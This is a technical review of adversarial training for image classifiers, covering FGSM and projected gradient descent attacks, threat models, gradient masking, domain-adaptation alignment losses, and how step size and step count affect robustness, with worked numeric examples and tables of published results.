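# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent: attack settings, added losses and domain adaptation

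## Adversarial examples and domain adaptation

Adversarial training teaches a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the network's output. An image classifier trained in the ordinary way can label nearly every photograph in a test set correctly and still fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. In adversarial training, an algorithm generates such copies while the network is learning, and the network learns to label them correctly. Since 2018, researchers have combined this method with domain adaptation, which deals with training data that differs from the data a model will be used on. Some hope to get more robustness from the same training images, while others want a robust model for unlabelled images.

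### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input altered almost imperceptibly so that a model misclassifies it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses nearly the same definition. Szegedy and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and it found a barely visible one for every sample on every network they studied. In one set of altered photographs, the image classifier AlexNet labelled every photograph "ostrich", regardless of its subject.

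The direction of a change to an input matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced the accuracy of small classifiers to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet half of the classifications stayed correct. Adversarial examples also transfer between models to a degree. Szegedy and colleagues built examples against a network with two layers of 200 units, and these fooled a network with layers of 100 units on 20.3% of inputs. Somewhat larger random noise did not fool the second network on any input.

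### The threat model

Robustness is always robustness to some set of changes. A threat model fixes that set, together with what the attacker knows.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define a set of allowed perturbations for each input. They use the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest entry, so the attacker may change all input values at once, each by at most ε. With pixel values scaled to the range 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify the ℓ∞ limit by the precision of the data. They argue that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image discards them. Later experiments mostly use a larger ε,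 for which the ball only roughly captures which images look the same to a person. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change many values by more than ε, but a person would still name the same object.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes black-box attacks that use the model's confidence scores from those that use only the final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, creates adversarial examples with full knowledge of it, and uses them against the real target. Researchers usually test defences in the white-box setting because it comes closest to the worst case.

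NIST's scheme classifies an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights as "gray-box", whereas Song, Wang and colleagues (2018) classify the same attacker as black-box in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*. Black-box results from two papers may therefore involve different kinds of attacker.

### Logits, cross-entropy and KL divergence

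The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which for a single example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 at p = 0.99, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.61 at p = 0.01. Training changes the weights to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

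The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two predictions with each other:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p and q are two lists of class probabilities, for example the predictions on a clean image and on its altered copy. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. Unlike cross-entropy against a true label, it can be used on unlabelled data.

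### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues' search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Write L for the loss and g for its gradient with respect to the input. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Each term depends only on its own δᵢ, so the terms can be maximised one by one: δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive, and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. The approximate gain in loss is ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|, and the attack is

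x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

For example, a linear classifier with three inputs might have the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and choose class A when the weighted sum is positive and class B when it is negative. The input x = (0.2, 0.1, 0.4) belongs to class A and scores 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5. To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score, so they move each input by ε = 0.2 against the sign of its weight, which gives x′ = (0, 0.3, 0.2). The score falls by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.7, to −0.2, and the decision changes to class B. If a logistic function converts scores into probabilities, the probability of class A drops from 0.62 to 0.45, the cross-entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.80, and the KL divergence from the clean to the altered prediction is 0.06. Random changes are much less effective, since only one of the eight ways to move all three inputs by exactly 0.2 pushes the score below zero.

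The example also shows why images are so vulnerable. If n inputs have weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the score by up to εmn. For 784 pixels, with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the shift can reach 7.84.

For a linear classifier, FGSM exactly maximizes the loss within the ball, because the gradient of the score is the same everywhere and the loss always rises as the score of the correct class falls. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this case on a logistic regression model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

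In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves away from x, so the best direction at x may no longer be the best after a small step. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for one step to work, and it often does. A deeper MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of their FGSM examples. But deep networks are not exactly linear. Many are piecewise linear, meaning linear within each of many small regions of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced these regions and found that an input and its FGSM copy lie in different ones, with more boundaries in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. One step can therefore fool a network and still miss the point in the ball with the highest loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduces this problem by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each.

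### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and gradient masking

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a named attack at a stated ε. Researchers can measure clean accuracy directly, but the robust accuracy they measure depends on how good the attack is. An input that the model classifies correctly after one attack may still be misclassified after a better one, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst allowed change.

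Gradient masking is the main way that limit misleads. A model masks its gradients when they send attacks in useless directions even though successful attacks exist. Suppose the linear classifier above rounds every input to the nearest tenth before computing the score. Very small changes to x now leave the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and FGSM does not move the input. The classifier looks perfectly robust, but the point (0, 0.3, 0.2) still scores −0.2.

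Researchers have published many defences of this sort. NIST describes how attackers broke several of them by replacing the useless gradient with an approximate one, and how another group circumvented 13 defences with attacks adapted to each. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024) ran two simple checks in *DART*. They increased ε until robust accuracy fell to zero, as it must once the attacker may change an image beyond recognition, and they added attack steps until further steps made no difference. Many papers also report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as a common test.

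### Unsupervised domain adaptation

A classifier trained on computer-generated images may do badly on photographs, even when no attacker has altered them. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) uses labelled examples from a source domain and unlabelled examples from a target domain to train a model with low error on the target.

Much of the field rests on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 and that Wang and colleagues take as their starting point:

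target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + joint error

The divergence measures how well classifiers of the kind in use can tell source inputs from target inputs. The joint error is the total error, over both domains, of the best single classifier. Computing it requires target labels, and most methods assume it is small. They work on the other two terms, using ordinary training to lower the source error and an alignment loss to lower the divergence. The alignment loss makes the network's internal outputs, or features, statistically similar for the two domains.

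Three alignment losses recur in the literature. In its simplest form, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the mean source feature and the mean target feature. *Deep Domain Confusion* (2014) added this distance to the classification loss. The distance can be zero even when the distributions differ. For example, if a feature takes the values −1 and 1 equally often in the source and −3 and 3 equally often in the target, both means are zero, so the loss is zero too. The general version of MMD uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points, to map the features into a richer space, and compares the means there. *Deep Subdomain Adaptation Network for Image Classification* (2021) explains that, for suitable kernels, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Gaussian kernels have this property, but *Transferability in Deep Learning*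 (2022) points out that the linear kernel does not.

Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares covariances, that is, how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define the loss as

CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / 4d²

where C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target features, d is the number of features, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between entries. In the example just given the variances are 2 and 18, so the loss is 16² / 4 = 64. CORAL has the opposite blind spot: if the target values were 9 and 11, the variances would match and the loss would be zero, however far apart the means.

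A network trained only to align the domains can map every input to a single point, which makes the CORAL loss zero and classification impossible. Sun and Saenko therefore add the CORAL loss, with a weight λ, to the classification loss on the source domain. On a benchmark with 31 kinds of office objects, their method averaged 72.1% accuracy on the target domains, against 70.1% without adaptation and 70.6% with the simple matching of means. The gain is modest, but *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) still uses the formula unchanged.

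The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), described in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trains a second, small classifier to tell from the features whether an input came from the source or the target, instead of comparing statistics chosen in advance. If this domain classifier's error rate is e, then 2(1 − 2e) estimates the divergence, which is 2 when the classifier separates the domains perfectly and 0 when it does no better than chance. The rest of the network learns features on which the domain classifier fails. A gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier allows both to be trained in one ordinary training run. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass, so the same update that lowers the domain classifier's loss changes the features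 to raise it.

"Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks" tested gradient reversal on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of 150 points each as the source and a new, unlabeled copy rotated by 35 degrees as the target. A standard network separated the source crescents but misclassified some target points. With gradient reversal, the network classified both sets perfectly. "Adversarial" in DANN's name refers to training the features against the domain classifier, not to perturbing inputs.

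All three losses compare whole domains and ignore classes. As Song and colleagues note, perfect alignment does not guarantee that examples with the same label end up near each other. Pseudo-labels add class information. A model predicts labels for the unlabelled target examples, and training treats those predictions as true, which can reinforce the model's mistakes.

### Two uses of domain adaptation in adversarial training

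Domain adaptation meets adversarial training in two quite different ways.

Song and colleagues proposed the first, which treats clean inputs as one domain and their adversarial copies as the other. Each altered image keeps the label of its original, so labels are plentiful, but the adversarial examples lack variety. FGSM produces only one altered copy per image, always on the boundary of the ball, and a network trained on such copies may learn to resist little else. An alignment loss between clean and adversarial features is meant to extend the robustness to attacks not used in training.

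In the second use, the domains are two real datasets, such as photographs and sketches, and the aim is robustness on the unlabelled one, the target. Standard adversarial training cannot be applied directly to the target images because its attacks raise the loss with respect to the correct label, which these images lack. Success in the first setting is weak evidence of success in the second, where a method must also cope with wrong pseudo-labels and a real difference between datasets.

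Ordinary UDA does not solve the second problem by itself. Wang and colleagues adapted a classifier without any defence from photographs to sketches of the same seven kinds of object, then attacked it at ε = 2/255. The figures are percentages of sketches classified correctly.

| Alignment loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 74.0 | 24.0 | 5.6 |
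| MMD | 68.7 | 23.4 | 11.0 |
| CORAL | 68.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

The DANN model appears about twice as robust under PGD as the MMD model does under AutoAttack, but it is the less robust of the two when both are tested with AutoAttack.

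## The original PGD adversarial training procedure

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used a multi-step version of FGSM in 2016, and Mądry and colleagues later built a training method around it. They stated the objective that adversarial training should minimise and argued from experiments that PGD solves the harder part, the inner maximisation, well enough. Most later methods change one part of this procedure or add to it.

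### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss E[L(θ, x, y)] over inputs x with labels y. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

minimise ρ(θ) = E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ] over θ

S is the set of allowed perturbations, here the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that maximum loss.

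A low value of this objective guarantees robustness. If the cross-entropy stays below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 everywhere in the ball around an image, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half at every point in the ball, so no allowed perturbation changes the predicted class. The guarantee holds only for the true maximum loss over the ball, so a low loss under a weaker attack such as FGSM does not establish it.

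The loss of a deep network is not convex in the weights and not concave in the input, so there is no general guarantee that gradient steps will find the best weights or the worst perturbation.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD approaches the inner maximum in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection onto the allowed set. For the ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the nearest limit. Attacks on images also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The gradient is computed at the current point xₜ. An early version of the paper omits the step index, which implies that the gradient is the same at every step, and the 2018 conference version corrects this.

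Taking the sign of the gradient moves every value with a nonzero gradient by exactly α at each step, whatever the gradient's size. Mądry and colleagues chose this because it makes the step size easier to set.

The attack begins at a random start, a point drawn uniformly from the ball, rather than at the clean image. The linear classifier used to explain FGSM can illustrate the whole process. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), the input is (0.2, 0.1, 0.4), ε is 0.2, and a negative score means the attack has succeeded. In this example, α is 0.1 and the random start is (0.3, 0.05, 0.55).

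| Step | Point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.3, 0.05, 0.55) | 0.825 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.15, 0.45) | 0.475 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.25, 0.35) | 0.125 |
| 3 | (0, 0.3, 0.25) | −0.175 |
| 4 | (0, 0.3, 0.2) | −0.2 |

Without projection, the third step would have taken the second value to 0.35, which is outside the ball. After four steps, PGD is at the same corner that FGSM reached in one. The extra steps help only in deep networks, where the signs of the gradient can change between steps.

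### The training loop

PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT) replaces every training input with one that PGD has found:

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples.
2. Move each input to a random point in the ball of radius ε around it.
3. Keep the weights fixed and take K steps of size α, projecting after each one.
4. Compute the cross-entropy of the network's predictions on the resulting inputs, using the original labels.
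5. Treat those inputs as constants, compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
6. Go on to the next batch.

The clean inputs never enter the loss. The attack needs K gradient computations per batch besides the one for the weights, so training with K = 7 takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within a batch, because every example gets a new random start each time it reappears.

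### Danskin's theorem and where it fails

The update in step 5 treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though it depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s.

Take a single example, write g(θ, δ) for its loss, and let φ(θ) be the maximum of g over δ. Assume that S is compact (closed and bounded, for a ball like this one) and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and is continuous in θ and δ. Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h:

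φ′(θ; h) = max_{δ*} h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

The maximum runs over all perturbations δ* that attain the highest loss. If only one perturbation does, the formula reduces to ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*). The gradient of the worst-case loss is then the ordinary gradient at the worst-case input, so step 5 is correct.

Most deep networks violate the smoothness assumption. They use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero and that training will never land exactly on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead uses a more general form of the theorem that covers functions with kinks.

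PGD also returns a local maximum, but the theorem requires a global one. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This guarantee is much weaker than the theorem's, and it can amount to no progress at all. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a small example in which the inner problem is to maximise max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x′ = 1, but the function is flat for all negative x′, so a gradient attack that starts at a negative x′ does not move. The gradient for the weights is zero at that point, and training stops.

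The third gap is in a corollary to Danskin's theorem that the original paper presents as proved. It states that, at any maximiser, the negative gradient is a descent direction for φ if it is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, gives a simple counterexample in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let g = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update moves θ below zero. But |θ| is smallest at zero, so any step from there raises the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

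The proof shows that φ rises along the gradient, then wrongly concludes that φ must fall in the opposite direction. This conclusion holds for smooth functions, but |θ|, for example, rises in both directions from zero.

Exact ties may be rare, but near ties cause the same problem at ordinary learning rates. At θ = 0.01 the maximiser is unique and the gradient is correct, yet a step of 0.1 moves θ to −0.09 and multiplies the loss by nine. Real networks seem to have many maximisers, since Cevher reports that perturbations optimised from different starting points stay well apart while reaching similar losses.

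Latorre and colleagues derived an alternative update from a corrected reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, it raised robustness faster early in training and gave more stable runs than the PGD update. However, PGD training still did better on the kind of network used in practice, with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a layer that rescales its inputs using statistics of the batch). They say that current theory cannot explain why.

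So the case for step 5 is mostly empirical. In the 2017 runs, the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also says that the theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, but that the training works in practice.

### The loss landscape

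If PGD often stopped at poor local maxima, adversarial training would use the wrong points. Mądry and colleagues checked for this using five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball, ran it until the loss levelled off, and recorded the final loss.

The final losses for each image lay close together, with no outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as one would expect for two random points in the ball, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. The loss dipped along the straight line between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point. The ball therefore contains many separate maxima of nearly equal height, and PGD reaches a similar loss whichever one it finds.

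From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients of the loss will find significantly better maxima than PGD. A network that resists PGD should therefore resist all such "first-order" attacks. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a cipher only has to withstand attackers with realistic computing power.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule out isolated higher maxima. If PGD reaches a maximum from only one start in 100,000, then 100,000 runs have more than a one-in-three chance of missing it. Such maxima are easy to miss in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a box 99% as wide as the ball in every dimension fills only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ball's volume, so random starts would practically never fall inside it.

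A more basic limitation is that all the runs used the same attack. If a network masks its gradients, every run may stall at a similarly low loss, and the losses will be just as concentrated. Croce and Hein (2020) found a clear case in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. An improved form of PGD that maximised cross-entropy left another research group's CIFAR-10 network with 79.67% accuracy, while the same algorithm with a different loss reduced it to 41.16%. Both attacks used only gradients, so PGD on cross-entropy is not always close to the strongest first-order attack.

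Maximising the loss also does not guarantee a misclassification. Suppose one point in the ball gives the three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the correct class first, and another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.80, but the network misclassifies only the second. An attack that perfectly maximised cross-entropy would choose the first point and fail. Cevher therefore argues that the attacker should maximise the difference between a wrong class's logit and the correct one's, which is positive exactly when the network scores that wrong class above the correct one.

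### Network capacity

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem does not give a robust classifier if the lowest achievable loss is high. Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification needs larger networks because it requires a more complicated decision boundary. For example, a straight line may separate two sets of points but still cut through the squares of radius ε around them.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used networks of increasing size on MNIST, starting with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubling the size. The smallest networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they learned to predict the same class for every image. If a network ignores its input, changing the image cannot raise its loss, and with ten equally common classes that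 loss need not exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If a small network cannot get its worst-case loss below that by using the image, it does better on the training objective by ignoring the image.

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a residual network (a standard image classifier with shortcut connections between layers) with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The table gives percent accuracy at ε = 8/255, with 20 steps for the PGD attack.

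| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM examples | Simple | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| On FGSM examples | Wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| On PGD examples | Simple | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| On PGD examples | Wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The networks trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM-attacked images better than clean ones and had no robustness to PGD. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. Because the perturbation depends on the correct label, the network can learn to infer the label from it, an effect known as label leaking. At smaller ε, the loss is closer to linear and FGSM finds nearly the same points as PGD, so one-step training is more reasonable.

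The results for capacity are more mixed than the paper's emphasis suggests. Widening the PGD-trained network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy on test images by only 2.1 points. The loss on adversarial training examples fell from 1.11 to 0.0218, so the wide network fit them almost perfectly, but most of its resistance to attacks on training images did not carry over to new ones.

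### The 2017 settings and results

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 with K = 40 steps of size α = 0.01. This ε is large, because an attacker with an ε above 0.5 could turn every image uniformly grey. The network had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. For CIFAR-10, they used the wide residual network and ε = 8/255, with K = 7 steps of size α = 2/255.

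They then tested the networks with several attacks. In a test with restarts, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly in every run. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| PGD, more steps (100 and 20) | 91.8 | 45.8 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3 | – |
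| PGD on the difference between logits | 94.0 | 46.8 |
| Strongest transfer attack from a separately trained copy | 95.7 | 64.2 |

An ordinarily trained MNIST network of the same design reached 99.2% accuracy on clean images but only 6.4% under FGSM, so adversarial training improved robustness greatly. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues called the robustness "still far from satisfactory". Twenty restarts of the 40-step attack on MNIST reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so the starting point mattered for some images, even if the losses in the landscape experiment were usually similar.

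Part of the success on MNIST comes from the dataset. Mądry and colleagues found that the trained network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter applies a threshold to each pixel. If the threshold is β, changes of up to ε cannot affect the output for any pixel darker than β − ε. This works well for images that are mostly black and white, but training had tuned the thresholds to the ε it used, and accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger values. On CIFAR-10 the decline was smoother. When the researchers built thresholds into a network by hand without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image.

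The early version of the paper also reported that the MNIST network kept quite good accuracy when the perturbation was instead limited to an ℓ2 norm (ordinary straight-line length) of 4.5. Mądry and colleagues withdrew this claim in a revised version because changes of that size can alter which digit a person sees, and because later work had found that PGD overestimated the network's ℓ2 robustness. They suggest that the network's threshold filters masked the gradients. Under an attack that used only the network's decisions and no gradients, the network was much less robust than it had been under PGD, though still more robust than an ordinary one.

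### Later attacks on the 2017 networks

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited others to break their networks in two contests, *mnist challenge* and *cifar10 challenge*. For the MNIST contest, they released the training code for a network built by the same method but kept its weights secret. Late in 2017 they published the weights and opened the contests to white-box attacks. These networks differ slightly from the ones in the paper. Croce and Hein measured clean accuracies of 98.53% on MNIST and 87.14% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.8% and 87.3% in the original results.

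The table shows how robust accuracy fell as the attacks improved. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, includes one attack that needs no gradients.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start (100 and 20 steps) | 92.52 | 47.04 |
| PGD with restarts (50 and 10) | 89.62 | 45.21 |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack, August 2018 | 88.79 | 44.71 |
| AutoAttack, 2020 | 88.50 | 44.04 |
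| Guided Local Attack, August 2021 | 88.00 | – |

The Guided Local Attack still led the MNIST list when the contest closed in May 2022. Nearly four years of submissions had brought the model's accuracy 1.62 points below its accuracy under PGD with restarts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 3 points lower under AutoAttack than under a single PGD run, and using ten restarts of PGD accounts for more than half of that difference.

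These drops in accuracy are small by the standards of the field. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 models from published defences without a random component. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure, and for 8 of those 13 it was more than 30 points below. Several defences whose inventors had claimed record robustness were much weaker than the 2017 network.

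Gradient attacks were stronger on the CIFAR-10 network, while Square Attack, which searches at random without using gradients, was stronger on the MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, the best single gradient attack reduced accuracy to 44.28%, compared with 53.10% for Square Attack. On MNIST, a single run of Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, which was lower than PGD achieved with 50 restarts. The best gradient attack in the set reduced it to 90.57%. The MNIST result shows that even on a network trained against PGD, a search without gradients can find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. This does not contradict the original conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients.

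Newer training methods have produced much more robust networks than the 2017 one. As of April 2026, the 2017 network ranked 79th of 99 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The top entry, which used a larger network and 300 million additional synthetic training images, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images.

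## Attack step size and number of steps

The radius ε of the training attack comes from the threat model, so researchers mostly tune the step size α and the number of steps K. A good value for either depends on the other, because their product αK limits how far the attack can move an input.

### Total step length

K steps of size α move each input value by at most αK. An attack that begins at the clean image needs αK ≥ ε to reach the edge of the ε-ball. With a random start, a value may begin near one edge and need to move by up to 2ε to reach the opposite one.

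For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. In units of 1/255, these steps total 14, which is enough to move a perturbation value from the centre of its allowed range to the edge (8) but not from one edge to the other (16). If the gradient keeps its sign throughout, a value fails to reach the edge it moves towards only when its random start is within 2 units of the opposite edge. This happens to one value in eight, and such a value ends at most 2 units short. Ten steps of the same size total 20, which is enough to cross the whole range.

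Some slack is useful because the sign of the gradient can change between steps. A step in the wrong direction reduces progress by up to 2α because the attack needs another step to undo it. With one reversal, ten steps move the attack 16 units, the width of the ball, while seven steps move it only 10.

The table compares these settings with three others. PATDA is PGD training with an added alignment loss between clean and adversarial examples. The last row is for the smaller radius of 2/255.

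| Setting | ε | α | K | αK | αK / ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2017 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 14/255 | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10, ten steps | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 20/255 | 2.5 |
| MNIST, 2017 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| PATDA | ε | ε/4 | 10 | 2.5ε | 2.5 |
| Smaller radius | 2/255 | 1/255 | 5 | 5/255 | 2.5 |

A ratio of 1 is enough to reach either edge of the allowed range from the clean image, and a ratio of 2 is enough from any random start. The MNIST attack has a ratio below 2, so a pixel value can reach the far edge from only two thirds of starting positions. This mainly affects the grey pixels along a digit's outline, because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white and pixels must stay between 0 and 1. A black pixel can only move between 0 and 0.3, which a total length of 0.4 covers.

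An attack can be weak even if its steps are long enough in total to cross the ball. A single step of 2ε can cross the ball from any starting point, but it relies on one gradient, as FGSM does. If α is 2ε or more, every PGD step ends at a corner of the ball, so the attack never tries the points in between.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) measured what happens when the total length of the steps is too small. The attack was run on an already trained classifier that separates malicious from harmless network traffic, so the results concern attacks at test time, not training. Rajhans and Khawarev kept the number of steps K at 10, varied the step size α, and averaged the classifier's accuracy over radii from 0 to 0.3. A lower average means a stronger attack.

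| Attack | αK | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 71.3 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.1 | 76.1 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.2 | 72.4 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.5 | 67.9 |
| PGD, α = 0.1 | 1.0 | 67.4 |

PGD was a weaker attack than a single FGSM step until its total length (step size times number of steps) exceeded the largest radius. FGSM always moves to the edge of the ball, but ten PGD steps of 0.005 move a value by at most 0.05. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute PGD's weakness to clipping at the edge, but clipping doesn't affect an attack that never reaches the edge. They recommend a step size of α = ε/K for K steps, which makes the total length exactly ε, so a value reaches the edge only if every step moves it in the same direction. Their strongest attacks had total lengths of 1.7 and 3.3 times the largest radius.

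### The effect of more steps in training

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) varied the number of steps in the training attack. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested them all with the same, much stronger combination of attacks. In a second series, they added 500,000 unlabelled images with pseudo-labels. The table gives α and αK in units of 1/255 and accuracies in percent.

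| K | α | αK | Clean | Robust | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 70.31 | 33.48 | 41.79 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 87.84 | 47.75 | 53.93 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 87.98 | 47.91 | 55.49 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14.3 | 86.32 | 50.05 | 57.93 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 85.90 | 51.31 | 58.87 |

The step size was α = max(1.25ε/K, 0.007), where K is the number of steps. Up to K = 4, the steps therefore add up to the same total of 10 units (1.25ε). Going from one step to two added 14 points of robust accuracy, partly because training with one step can collapse. Going from two to four added only 0.16 points, or 1.56 with the extra images.

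Only the last three rows isolate the effect of K, because they hold α fixed. Doubling the number of steps from 8 to 16 raises robust accuracy by 1.26 points, or 0.94 with the extra images. Between K = 4 and K = 8, the total length also changes, and robust accuracy rises by 2.14 points. (The paper's text gives 2.59, which does not match its own table.) Greater reach may explain part of this gain, because a total length of 10 units lets a value cross to the far edge from only five eighths of starting positions. From K = 10 onwards, the attack can cross from any start, so the last half point of improvement probably comes from recomputing the gradient more often.

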